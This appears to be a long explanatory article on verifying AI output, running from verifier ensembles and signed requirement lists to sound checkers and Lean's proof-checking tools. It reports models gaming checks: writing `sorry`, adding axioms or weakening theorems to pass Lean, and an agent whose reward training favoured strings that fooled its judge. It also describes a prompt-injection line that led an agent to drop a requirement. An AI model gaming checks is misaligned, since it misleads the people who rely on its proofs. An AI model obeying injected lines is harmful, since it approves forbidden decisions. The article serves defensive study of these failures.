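Shared errors reduce or eliminate this gain. Suppose that every verifier misjudges the same 5% of candidates, and that on the rest each verifier errs independently, at a rate that keeps its overall accuracy at 90%. A majority of three is then right in 94.2% of cases and a majority of five in 94.9%, and adding more verifiers cannot raise accuracy above 95%. If the verifiers make all their errors on the same candidates, accuracy stays at 90% however many of them vote.

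For security, a developer might reject a candidate if any of five verifiers rejects it. If each verifier wrongly accepts 10% of bad candidates and the errors are independent, only one bad candidate in 100,000 gets through. But if each also wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates, again independently, the system rejects 41% of them. And if the errors are not independent, and all five verifiers wrongly accept the same 5% of bad candidates, that 5% gets through.

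Real models do share blind spots. Neef and colleagues tested six models from five developers, and none found the flaw in Responsive Lightbox, one of the four plugins, in any of 90 runs. The flaw lets an attacker plant a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. Claude also reported an SQL injection in all 25 runs on an application with no database, so a majority vote over those runs would have confirmed a false report.

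*The History Is the Detector* gives a better idea of how much misses overlap. The IBM researchers took an old version of wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections, and located 64 flaws in its code that later releases had fixed. They scanned it with five set-ups, which together used four models from three developers. The best set-up found 33 of the flaws, and 21 were missed by all five. If the misses had been independent, only about 14 flaws would have gone unfound, counting the two set-ups built on IBM's own system as one. Some of the overlap did not come from the models, because four of the 21 flaws were in files that none of the scanners could read.

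Repeated runs of the same model can also be less independent than they look. In the Pillow scans, each request to the model contained about six pieces of code. When the model's verdict on one piece changed between runs, its verdicts on others in the same request tended to change too (a correlation of 0.71). Changes in different requests were practically uncorrelated. Because verdicts in the same request are partly dependent on each other, the researchers keep requests small.

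Whether adding a different model helps depends on the task. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 security flaws across all their set-ups. The best set-up found 60% of them in its two runs, and 14% were found by exactly one model, so a team relying on any single model would have missed many of them. In the Pillow test, ten runs of the small model GPT-5 mini covered between 97% and 99% of what each of several stronger models found in one run. Every model in that test answered the same narrow question about the same pieces of code, whereas Galea Curmi and Wilde's agents investigated whole files. The IBM researchers also did not confirm that the Pillow test's findings were real.

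Repeated runs cannot find flaws that never reach the model. The old version of Pillow contained 21 flaws that later became public. The conventional first stage of the scan passed only five of them to the model, so no number of model runs could have found the other 16. The model reported four of the five at least once in ten runs, though a typical run reported only one.

### Two checkers, the same decisions

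In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a model-based verifier with a deterministic one by giving both the same things to judge. They used a simulated office system in which several agents together handle a request, such as an application for access to a computer system. One agent lists the request's requirements, two others each propose values for some of the settings, and a fourth combines the proposals into a decision. Each of the 48 invented tasks had three settings and two mandatory requirements.

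The first agent had to write each requirement as a quotation from the request and a formula, such as a limit on the sum of two settings. Ordinary code then evaluated the formulas on the final decision. A language model received the same list and decision and had to say whether the decision broke any requirement. The researchers recorded its answer but did not act on it, so it could not influence what either checker saw.

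In the runs where an attacker fed false information to one of the agents, 61 decisions broke a requirement of the original request. The code flagged 48 of them (79%) and the model flagged 36 (59%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 7 to 34 percentage points. In runs without an attack, 28 decisions met every requirement, and the code raised 12 fewer false alarms on them than the model.

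The deterministic verifier missed 13 bad decisions because a language model had written the list of requirements it checked against, and the list was sometimes wrong. When the researchers supplied a correct list, the system never went ahead with a decision that broke a requirement.

An attacker can exploit that weakness. The system normally signs the list cryptographically, so that any change made between one agent and the next is detected. When an attacker altered a requirement on the way, the system with unsigned lists went ahead with a forbidden decision in 79% of runs, and the system with signed lists never did. But the signature protects the list only after the first agent has written it. The researchers added one hostile line to the request before that agent read it, telling it, for example, to leave out a requirement. The code enforced whatever list the agent then wrote, and the share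 of runs that ended in a forbidden decision rose from 15% to 38% with one model and from 17% to 97% with another.

The comparison between the two checkers is narrow. All 61 decisions came from Qwen3-8B, a small model running without its reasoning mode, and the researchers did not try a stronger checker. They repeated the experiment with two other models, but those broke requirements only 4 and 11 times, too rarely for a proper test. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes with formulas about three whole numbers, but it would still have no advantage over code that evaluates them in microseconds and always gets them right.

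### Is a 99% defence worth having?

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) rejects an argument he often hears, that a defence against prompt injection is worthwhile if it works 99% of the time because no security fix is perfect. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, which programmers can prevent with parameterized queries. These send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. If a programmer forgets to use one somewhere, somebody can report the mistake, and fixing it makes the protection complete again. Willison argues that if the best available defence had stopped only 99% of SQL injections, nothing that relies on a database would be safe.

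Willison first made the argument in 2022, in a series of posts called *Prompt injection*, against the common proposal to protect language models with more AI. It rests partly on the retry calculation, since an attacker who can keep trying will find the remaining 1%. It also rests on the difficulty of fixing a model-based verifier. When a text fools one, the developer can block that text or add another check, as Froger and colleagues did, but cannot tell how many similar texts remain. A query without parameters is easier to fix because the programmer knows exactly what went wrong and how to rule it out.

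Imperfect defences still reduce harm, especially in layers. If an attack has to pass two independent verifiers that each accept 1% of wrong outputs, only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 63% against a single verifier. The benefit is smaller if the verifiers tend to accept the same wrong outputs. Even if they are independent, 10,000 attempts bring the attacker's chance back to about 63%, but many attackers cannot make that many because each failure costs money or may expose them.

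Figures from the study by Chen and colleagues support the reply. They also ran versions of their office system with no checker and with a language model as the checker, which could send a decision back once and then block it. The table shows how often each version went ahead with a decision that broke a requirement, in 48 runs per cell with Qwen3-8B.

| Attack | No checker | Model as checker | Signed list checked by code |
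|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 19% | 15% |
| False information to one of the proposing agents | 65% | 17% | 15% |
| False information to the deciding agent | 52% | 19% | 13% |
| Requirement altered on the way | 92% | 52% | 0% |

Even this weak checker prevented about two thirds of the bad decisions in the first three rows, largely by blocking them. But it also lowered the share of tasks that the system completed correctly without an attack, from 44% to 35%. With the signed list and the code, that share stayed at 44%.

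The verifier model helped much less when an attacker altered a requirement in transit, because it compared the decision with the altered list. With another model, gpt-oss-20b, the system made a forbidden decision in 83% of runs under this attack, with or without the verifier.

These results show that an imperfect verifier can prevent a lot of harm from accidents and from attacks that follow a fixed script. They do not refute Willison's argument, because none of the attacks adapted to the checker or kept trying until something worked. A company may reasonably add such a verifier to make its system safer, but the verifier's approval does not guarantee safety against a determined attacker. Willison's comparison is also limited, because it assumes that a complete fix exists, as one does for SQL injection. Where nobody has found one, the options are a partial defence, no defence, or not building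 the system.

### Where a model has to judge

A deterministic checker can only apply written rules, and for many questions nobody has managed to write them. Gaia2 uses a language model to compare messages because two emails can mean the same thing without sharing a sentence. Chen and colleagues could express every requirement as a formula because they had invented the tasks, and they note that this is often impossible for the requirements of real companies. An automated system also needs a language model to understand an ordinary request and translate it into formulas.

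*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) points out that conventional security scanners miss flaws that their rules do not cover. In the Pillow test, eight of the 21 known flaws never reached the model because the scanner had no rule for that type of weakness. The paper also notes that one language model can look for many kinds of flaw in many programming languages from a description in plain English, but its verdicts vary widely with the prompt and the surrounding material.

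Developers can reduce a model's errors by giving it less to decide. Gaia2's combined verifier uses code for exact comparisons and the model only for the rest. Narrower questions also help. In the study by Neef and colleagues, models generally found more flaws when the prompt named the type to look for than when it asked for any kind. A developer who doesn't know the type in advance can run the prompt once for each common type.

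Asking a model to review its own findings is easy but unreliable. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model reconsider its reports in a separate session and kept only those it still judged correct. They treat this as a filter, not proof, because a model can wrongly dismiss a real flaw. The filter's strictness depends heavily on the model. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes a system that looks for flaws in the low-level code and chip designs that a computer's other security features rely on. Three models proposed similar numbers of flaws, but the first review dismissed 47% of them with Gemini 4 Argon, 71% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude used the available tools much less often than the other two models before dismissing a finding.

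A much stronger test is to try to trigger the flaw. In both *Mjolnir* and the IBM system, an agent tries to write a proof of concept, an input or small program that triggers the flaw. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, an average run of *Mjolnir* began with 30 suspected flaws. Nine were still open after the final review, and about seven of those had a working proof of concept. The IBM system followed up 2,125 suspected flaws in 14 projects. It obtained direct evidence, such as a crash, for 644 and dismissed 1,099. For the remaining 382, it had an argument but no demonstration.

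A proof of concept lets people confirm a flaw without trusting the model that found it. If a program crashes on a given input, anyone can run the program on that input and see the crash. This works only for claims that a flaw exists. When a model reports that it has found no flaws, there is no equivalent test, and running the model again or using more models can only make a missed flaw less likely. To show that no input can trigger a certain flaw, someone has to state the property exactly and produce a proof that passes a sound checker.

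## Why can a fixed checker validate output from an unpredictable source?

A sound checker accepts only outputs that meet the specification, no matter what produced them. An unpredictable generator may produce more outputs that fail the check, but it can't make the checker accept an incorrect one.

To state this formally, let R(x, y) mean that output y meets the specification for input x, and let V be the checker. V is sound if, for every x and every y, R(x, y) holds whenever V accepts y. It follows that for every x and every probability distribution D over outputs,

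Pr[V accepts y, but R(x, y) is false] = 0, for y drawn from D.

The probability is zero because no output satisfies both conditions. D could describe a language model at any temperature, or an attacker who has read the checker's source code and learns from every rejection. The inheritance argument relies on a verifier that accepts some wrong outputs. A sound checker accepts none, regardless of how many times an attacker tries or what blind spots the generator has.

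The generator's success rate affects only the compute needed to get a passing output. If each attempt independently has a probability p of passing, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. If each attempt takes g units of compute to generate and c to check, the average total is (g + c)/p.

### Fifty guesses at the factors of 8,051

Suppose a user asks a language model for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, and 2% of its answers are right. A checker can test each answer with one multiplication. It rejects 79 × 103, which is 8,137, and accepts 83 × 97. The user will need about 50 attempts on average, but there is a 36% chance that the first 50 all fail, and it takes 228 attempts to raise the chance of success to 99%. An answer that passes is certain to be right, however many attempts failed before it.

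In the earlier example of 10,000 candidate solutions, a third of the solutions the verifier accepted were wrong. A sound and complete checker would have accepted exactly the 200 correct ones.

A Monte Carlo algorithm makes random choices and finishes within a fixed time, but its answer may be wrong. A Las Vegas algorithm also makes random choices, but its answer is always right and only its running time varies. A language model on its own is like a Monte Carlo algorithm. If it generates answers until one passes a sound checker, the combination is like a Las Vegas algorithm. A developer who limits the number of attempts may get no answer, but any answer that passes the checker will still be right.

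If the model's chance of success, p, is zero, the loop never produces an answer. Variation between runs is useful because a fully repeatable model that gets the factors wrong will give the same wrong factors every time it receives the same prompt.

### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Someone without a language model could factor 8,051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn. The first prime that divides it evenly is 83, the 23rd prime, so the search takes 23 divisions, while checking the answer takes one multiplication. This gap grows quickly as the number gets larger, and common encryption methods depend on it.

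Often an answer is hard to check by itself but easy to check with extra evidence, called a certificate. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses an example from graph theory that can be restated in terms of people. Suppose a host wants to divide guests between two rooms so that no two guests who dislike each other share a room. If a program reports only that this is impossible, the host has no easy way to tell whether it is right.

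A certifying program supplies evidence for either answer. If the division is possible, the program lists who goes in which room, and the host checks that each hostile pair is separated. If it is impossible, the program lists an odd number of guests who form a ring, each disliking the next. Neighbours in the ring would have to be in different rooms, but the rooms cannot alternate all the way round a ring with an odd number of guests.

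To be safe from wrong answers, the host only needs to understand why a ring proves that the division is impossible. The host does not need to know how the program found the ring, or even that a ring exists whenever the division is impossible. That last fact makes the method complete, because it means a certificate is always available.

### Where the idea comes from

People have long checked calculations without repeating them. McConnell and colleagues mention al-Khwarizmi, the ninth-century mathematician, who described a partial check for multiplication.

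The modern version began in 1968, when the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn conceived Automath, a language for writing proofs that a computer could check. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) calls it the first theorem prover that actually worked. De Bruijn pointed out that a program for checking proofs can be much simpler than the proofs themselves. The program only has to confirm that each step follows one of a small number of logical rules, so it can be short enough for a mathematician to read, even if the proof fills several megabytes.

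In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk describe the de Bruijn criterion, which a proof assistant meets if a small independent program can check its proofs. Someone who distrusts the proof assistant can then write their own checker and run it on the same proof.

In the 1970s, Robin Milner found a way to get reliable theorems without storing proofs. Paulson (2022) explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that Milner's first proof assistant, Stanford LCF, ran on a computer with little more than a megabyte of memory, which complete proofs soon filled. Its successor, Edinburgh LCF, carried out each proof step and then discarded it, keeping only the theorem. Theorems were a special type of data that only a small kernel of functions could create, each by applying a rule of logic. The rest of the system could search for proofs by any method, and its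 code could be badly written, but it could obtain a theorem only by calling those functions. However, a sceptic has to trust the kernel, because it leaves no proof for another program to check.

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) extended the idea to ordinary programs. Its method checks a program's answer each time the program runs, instead of proving the program correct on every input. According to a grant summary on Grantome, such a checker runs the program on several related inputs and gives a probabilistic guarantee for the original one.

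For example, suppose a program reports that two networks differ in more than the names of their points. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the networks differ, a correct program always answers correctly. If they are the same apart from the names, the shuffled network contains no information about which one the checker picked, so the program answers wrongly half the time. A false claim has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds.

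Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applied the idea to security. A computer has to run a program from a stranger, and its owner publishes a safety policy, for instance that the program may read only certain parts of memory. The procedure has four steps:

1. The sender compiles the program and adds notes stating what remains true each time a loop repeats.
2. A fixed procedure turns the code, the notes and the policy into a logical formula. If the formula is provable, the code obeys the policy.
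3. The sender proves the formula by any available means and attaches the proof to the code.
4. The recipient computes the formula again from the code that arrived and checks that the proof fits it.

Because the recipient recomputes the formula, the sender cannot pass off a valid proof about another program. If someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, the check nearly always fails, and when it still succeeds, the altered code is also safe. Necula contrasts this with cryptographic signatures, which show who produced a program but not whether it is safe, since trusted people also make mistakes.

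Certifying algorithms came out of work on LEDA, a software library. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher found a bug in its test for whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, and they concluded that programs in such libraries should supply certificates, which are evidence that their output is correct. Blum and Kannan had mostly checked programs without changing them, whereas a certifying program is written to produce this evidence. By 2010, McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms.

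Kleppmann (2025) likewise argues in *Prediction* that when language models write proofs, it "doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense" because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. The operating system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of code, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann expects language models to make such proofs much cheaper. People would still have to make sure that the proved property is the one they care about.

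The logic is the same as de Bruijn's, but each attempt now takes less time and effort. When proofs took experts years to write, a generator that usually failed was impractical. A language model can quickly produce one proof after another, discarding those that fail.

### A random checker can be sound

A checker can use randomness and still give a worst-case guarantee. Soundness then means that for every input and every wrong output, the checker accepts with probability at most some small number s, called the soundness error.

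A classic example is a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 for checking the product of two matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The University of Washington's *CSE525* course notes describe it as one of the first published uses of randomness in an algorithm. Someone supplies three n × n matrices A, B and C and claims that A times B equals C. The checker works as follows:

1. It draws a random list r of n zeros and ones.
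2. It multiplies B by r, and then A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r.
4. It accepts if the two final lists are the same.

This check takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list, each of which involves about n² multiplications of numbers (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*). For n = 1,000, that is about 3 million, compared with a billion for computing the product by the textbook method. Faster ways to multiply matrices exist, but they all take more than about n² steps.

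The checker always accepts C if it is right, but accepts it at most half the time if it is wrong. UC Riverside's *FreivaldsTrick* proves the second claim by choosing a wrong entry of C, in column i, and pairing each possible list r with the one that differs only at position i. Switching from one list to the other changes the discrepancy in the wrong entry's row by the size of the error. The discrepancy therefore cannot be zero for both lists, so at least one list in every pair exposes the mistake.

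The checker can repeat the test with new random lists and reject C if any round fails. After 20 rounds, the probability of accepting a wrong C is at most 2⁻²⁰, less than one in a million. After 50 rounds, it is below 10⁻¹⁵. IRIF's *INF 554* lecture notes compare errors this rare with cosmic rays. Based on a 1996 IBM study, the probability of a cosmic ray corrupting a given byte of memory in a given second was higher than the checker's probability of error after 50 rounds.

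Retrying can still help an attacker. With 20 rounds per check, an attacker who submits a million wrong products could have up to a 61% chance of getting one accepted. Doubling the rounds to 40 doubles the checker's work and reduces that chance to less than one in a million. In Freivalds' method, the rounds are independent for every possible wrong answer because the checker draws a new list each time. Running a model-based verifier more often gives no such assurance, because it may make the same mistake each time.

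Making this checker deterministic can make it unsound. If a developer always uses a list of ones to get repeatable verdicts, the checker compares only the total of each row. An attacker who knows this can add 5 to one entry and subtract 5 from another in the same row, and the checker will always accept the result. The random list protects the user only if the attacker has to commit to C before seeing the list.

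A model-based verifier's weakness is therefore that nobody has shown its probability of acceptance to be small for every wrong output, not that its verdicts are random.

### Models trained to prove their answers

A high average accuracy does not tell a user whether a particular answer is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a "Self-Proving model", which proves to a fixed verifier that each of its answers is correct. The work appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

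The verifier is an ordinary program, written by hand and proved sound. It receives the question and the answer, and may ask the model further questions over several rounds before it decides. If the answer is wrong, the verifier accepts it with probability at most s. This bound holds for every question and every possible opponent, including one that knows the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power.

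The guarantee about the model holds only on average. Amit and colleagues define the model's "verifiability" as the probability β that, on a question drawn from normal use, it gives an answer that the verifier accepts. Since the verifier accepts a wrong answer on at most a share s of the questions, the model must be right on at least β − s of them. A user with one important question can run the verifier on the model's answer to it. If the verifier rejects the answer, the user can ask again or find a better model.

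They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and the certificate is the pair 1 and −1, because 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. The verifier checks this sum and confirms that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides both also divides the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. No certificate can pass for a wrong answer, so s is zero.

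Amit and colleagues trained a small model, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and certificates | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and certificates, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, certificates and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

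The reinforcement learning rewarded the model only when the verifier accepted an attempt, so the model had to succeed sometimes already in order to learn. The single run took more than a month on one GPU. Adding the first few steps of the calculation to the training examples worked better and took about 75 minutes per run. The models also proved answers for many pairs that needed more steps than the training examples showed.

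The model in the second row was nearly always right, but it failed to prove about 39% of its correct answers. A user who relied on the verifier would have had to reject those answers, but would never have accepted a wrong one.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce certificates, but the task was easy, since Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors, with certificates, almost instantly. Each new task also needs its own trained model and its own verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts such hand-written verifiers with learned ones. A learned verifier could cover tasks for which nobody can write one by hand, but its soundness no longer follows from a proof about simple code.

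*Trust but Verify* (2026) uses an existing language model as the verifier in a similar exchange of questions and answers. It notes that such a verifier may reject good arguments and miss flaws in bad ones when it is near the limits of its knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, its verdicts were barely better than chance. Human verifiers can have the same problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly.

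### Can a deterministic checker be consistently wrong?

A deterministic checker with a bug may accept the same wrong output every time. The argument for trusting a checker assumes that it is sound, which determinism does not establish.

Separating generation from checking makes soundness easier to establish, because people have to get only the checker right. If another program checks the checker, that program needs checking too. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, argues that this chain ends only if the last tool is simple. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a checker designed for uses such as proof-carrying code, where a bug in the checker can be a security hole. Users of this checker have to trust fewer than 2,700 lines of code. A person can read that much code carefully, but not the billions of parameters in a large language model.

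People can also prove that a checker is correct, even when the program it checks is too complicated to verify. In *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, Rizkallah reports that researchers had used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify checkers from LEDA.

Even small checkers have had serious bugs, but a developer who learns of one can fix it and then run the corrected checker on everything the old version accepted.

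### What if the checker rejects good work?

A sound checker may reject correct outputs, which slows the process, but it never accepts incorrect ones. If it accepts a fraction q of correct outputs, a generator that is right with probability p needs 1/(pq) attempts on average. In the factoring example, rejecting half of the correct answers would raise the average from 50 attempts to 100.

A rejection therefore does not prove that the output is wrong. McConnell and colleagues note that the answer may be right and only the certificate faulty. This makes little difference to a user who will accept any correct answer, such as a company that wants new code, because the generator can try again. It matters more when there is only one candidate, such as a company's existing program, because the company has to find a proof for that program or change it. Rejection can also cause harm, for instance by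 delaying an urgent security fix.

If q is zero for a particular question, no number of attempts will help. A sound checker's usefulness depends on how often it accepts good work and on what the user can do when it rejects good work.

### What undecidability rules out

Some properties, such as whether a program will ever crash, are easy to state but undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case. This limit applies to a checker that receives only the program. If the checker also receives a certificate, such as a proof that the program never crashes, it only has to check the proof, which is easier than deciding the question itself.

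Consider a program that sets a counter to 0, adds 2 to it again and again, and crashes if the counter ever reaches 7. Running the program for a year would not prove that it never crashes. The statement "the counter is always even" does, and a checker needs to confirm only three things:

1. The statement is true at the start, because 0 is even.
2. It stays true, because an even number plus 2 is even.
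3. It rules out the crash, because 7 is odd.

The loop notes in proof-carrying code play the same role. Finding the right note can be extremely hard, and no method finds one for every safe program, but checking a proof that uses it is routine. As Barendregt and Wiedijk put it, provability is undecidable, but "being a proof of a given statement is decidable".

Undecidability means that every sound checker of this kind is incomplete. Suppose every program that never crashes had a certificate that the checker accepted. One could then run any program while trying every possible certificate in order of length. Eventually, either the program would crash or the checker would accept a certificate, which would settle whether the program ever crashes. No procedure can settle this for every program, so some safe programs must have no certificate that the checker accepts.

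Programmers can often avoid such programs. When they ask a language model for new code, they can reject a program whose safety is hard to prove and ask for a simpler one that does the same job. In practice, the difficulty is usually finding a proof that exists, and a better generator helps with that.

Some decidable problems have no convenient certificate, and McConnell and colleagues say that many problems still lack a known one. They prove that every program can be turned into a weak kind of certifying program without becoming much slower, but this requires a formal proof that the original program is correct. A language model has no such proof, so the theorem does not help there.

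Sometimes a user can ask for a weaker property that is easier to check. If a delivery company wants the shortest route through 200 towns, the checker needs evidence that no shorter one exists, which may mean ruling out a huge number of alternatives. If the company will accept any route under 5,000 kilometres, the checker only has to confirm that the route visits every town and add up the distances.

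## How are machine-generated mathematical proofs checked?

Lean has become the usual tool for checking mathematical proofs that language models write. The model writes a script of commands, which Lean turns into a fully detailed argument. A small program inside Lean, the kernel, then checks every step. Anyone who receives a proof from a model still has to confirm that the kernel checked it and that it proves the right theorem.

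### From script to verdict

Leonardo de Moura's talk *Lean: Machine-Checked Proofs as Infrastructure for AI and Science* (2026) uses a short theorem as an example: the square of an odd number is odd. De Moura created Lean. A complete version of the theorem and its proof could look like this:

```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ k : Nat, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_square (n : Nat) : IsOdd n → IsOdd (n * n) := by
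  intro ⟨k, h⟩
  exists 2 * k * k + 2 * k
  rw [h]
  ring
```

The line that begins with `def` defines a whole number n as odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1. The line that begins with `theorem` states what the author wants to prove, and everything after `by` is the proof script. Its commands, which Lean users call tactics, do the following:

1. `intro` assumes that n is odd and gives the name k to the number that makes it so, and the name h to the equation n = 2k + 1.
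2. `exists` proposes 2k² + 2k as the number that makes n² odd. It remains to prove that n² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.
3. `rw [h]` uses the equation h to replace n with 2k + 1.
4. `ring` multiplies out both sides. Each comes to 4k² + 4k + 1, so the proof is finished.

A part of Lean called the elaborator runs these tactics and builds a proof term, a piece of data that records the whole argument. Here the term is a function that takes a number n, a number k, and a proof that n = 2k + 1, and returns the number 2k² + 2k with a proof that n² is one more than twice that number. Given n = 7, k = 3, and a proof that 7 = 2 × 3 + 1, it returns 24 and a proof that 49 = 2 × 24 + 1.

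Every term in Lean has a type, such as "whole number" or "function from numbers to lists". Statements are also types, and a proof of a statement is a term of that type. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and accepts the theorem only if that type matches the statement. It never runs the tactics. If a bug in the `ring` tactic produced a faulty step, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the term. The elaborator does have bugs, as Niels Voss notes in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a forum discussion opened by Rute (2025). The kernel is there to catch the incorrect proofs that the elaborator lets through.

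### What the model gets back when a proof fails

Suppose the model had proposed 2k² + k in the second step. The last step would then have to prove that 4k² + 4k + 1 equals 4k² + 2k + 1, which is false for every k except 0. Lean would stop with an error at that line and show the equation it could not prove. The software that runs the model would put this message into the next prompt. The model could then use the equation to correct its proposal, since the right-hand side is 2k too small and the proposed number must therefore be k too small.

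Some error messages show that a statement is false, so a model that receives one needs a different statement, not another attempt at a proof. Lean's `decide` tactic, which tries to settle a statement by calculation, can produce such a message. *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the Lean Language Reference, includes an example in which `decide` proves that 2 + 2 is not 5. If someone tries to use it to prove that 1 is not equal to 1, the error message reports that the statement is false.

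Other errors have nothing to do with the mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a file that failed with several "Ambiguous term" errors while Claude was working on a much larger proof. Claude worked out that Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics for Lean, uses the name Gamma for both a family of groups of matrices and a function on complex numbers. It decided to write out the full name of the one it meant.

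A model that cannot find a proof may remove Lean's error message without proving the original theorem. It can write `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts for a missing proof, usually with a warning. It can declare the missing fact as an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof. Or it can change the theorem into an easier one. Lean allows all of these because mathematicians need them in unfinished work, so a user relying on a proof has to check for them.

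### Four checks, from the editor to comparator

The manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. A model can produce a malicious proof without intending to deceive anyone, because training that rewards every proof Lean accepts also rewards exploiting a bug in Lean. The Gaia2 agent's training similarly rewarded tangled strings of code that its judge accepted.

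The manual describes four checks, each stricter than the one before.

| Check | What it adds | What it still trusts | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Finds errors and gaps in this theorem's own proof | The statement, the imported files and any axioms in them | Everyday work |
| List of axioms | Finds gaps and extra axioms in everything the proof relies on | The statement and the honesty of whoever wrote the imported files | When a proof builds on other results |
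| lean4checker | Finds theorems that bypassed the kernel, and errors in Lean's record-keeping | The statement, the format of the stored files, and a computer that nobody has tampered with | Automatically, whenever a project changes |
| comparator | Stops deliberate deception, and bugs that affect only some kernels | A reference statement, the sandbox, comparator itself, and at least one sound kernel | Whenever a proof might be malicious |

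Two blue check marks appear beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof. They appear even if the proof uses a lemma (a smaller theorem proved along the way) whose own proof is just `sorry`.

The command `#print axioms` finds such gaps by listing the axioms a theorem depends on, since Lean records every `sorry` as an axiom. For an ordinary theorem, any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones is a warning sign. The standard axioms allow a proof to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, to pick an element from any collection known not to be empty, and to treat equivalent objects as equal.

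This command would have exposed some false proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model that writes Lean proofs. In April 2025, Wang Jingting noticed that the proofs relied on a bug in a 2024 version of Lean. When a tactic that searches for a useful lemma failed, it could fill the gap with `sorry` without warning. Voss recounts the case and thinks the resulting discussion may have led to comparator.

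Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a joke proof that takes a few lines and gets the blue check marks. For this proof, the command lists a fourth axiom, which shows that the proof relies on the result of a compiled program that the kernel did not check.

An empty or standard list of axioms does not guarantee that Lean's kernel has checked a theorem. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and such a program can add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it through the kernel. In 2023, Jannis Limperg used this method to "prove" a contradiction, and the list of axioms showed nothing unusual. The tool lean4checker reruns the kernel on the proofs that Lean has stored on disk, including any that skipped it the first time. But an attacker could exploit the tool's assumption that the stored files have a valid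 format, and it cannot help if a hostile program has already taken control of the computer. Hanson (2026), writing on Lean's forum, considers it useful only against basic tampering.

### How comparator separates the theorem from its proof

All of these checks start from the statement as Lean interprets it, which may differ from how a reader interprets it. A solution file could redefine the plus sign so that a + b means one more than the usual sum. The theorem "2 + 2 = 5" would then have a correct proof, with blue check marks and no suspicious axioms. A careful reader of the file would notice the redefinition, but it might be buried in thousands of lines.

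comparator deals with this by taking the statement from one file and the proof from another:

1. Someone trusted writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. They have to check this file and everything it imports.
2. The model, or anyone else, supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. comparator has Lean process the solution in a sandbox, which limits what a program inside it can do to the rest of the computer.
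4. Another tool exports the resulting statements, definitions and proof terms as plain data, with no programs left to run.
5. Outside the sandbox, comparator checks that the theorem matches the one in the challenge file, including every definition that the statement depends on. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and it sends the proof to one or more kernels.

The redefined plus sign fails at the last step because it has different meanings in the two files. A program that adds theorems without the kernel checking them also fails, because a kernel outside the sandbox checks the exported proof from scratch.

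Lean's instructions for comparator require that nobody has compiled the solution on the same computer before comparator runs, because hostile code could have altered the challenge file. They also warn against running the tool from an account with special privileges.

For potentially malicious proofs, the manual recommends the `--paranoid` option, which makes comparator use several independently written kernels. Lean comes with five: the official kernel; con-leche and con-ron, which are formally verified; lean4lean, which is partly verified; and nanoda. A false proof then has to get past every kernel in use, which normally requires a bug that they all share. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares kernels on a common set of tests, invites people to contribute more proofs that a kernel should reject.

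Using more kernels does not protect against a contradiction in Lean's logic, because they all apply the same rules. The manual lists the consistency of that logic among the remaining assumptions, along with a secure sandbox, correct code in comparator, and a challenge file that states the intended theorem.

The last assumption is harder to satisfy when the problem asks for an answer as well as a proof. For instance, a challenge file may leave a gap for the solution to say whether a conjecture is true, and require a proof that the conjecture holds exactly when the answer does. Lean's documentation for comparator calls this gap a definition hole. A solution could fill it with the conjecture itself, which would make the required proof trivial and leave the question open, so somebody has to read the answer.

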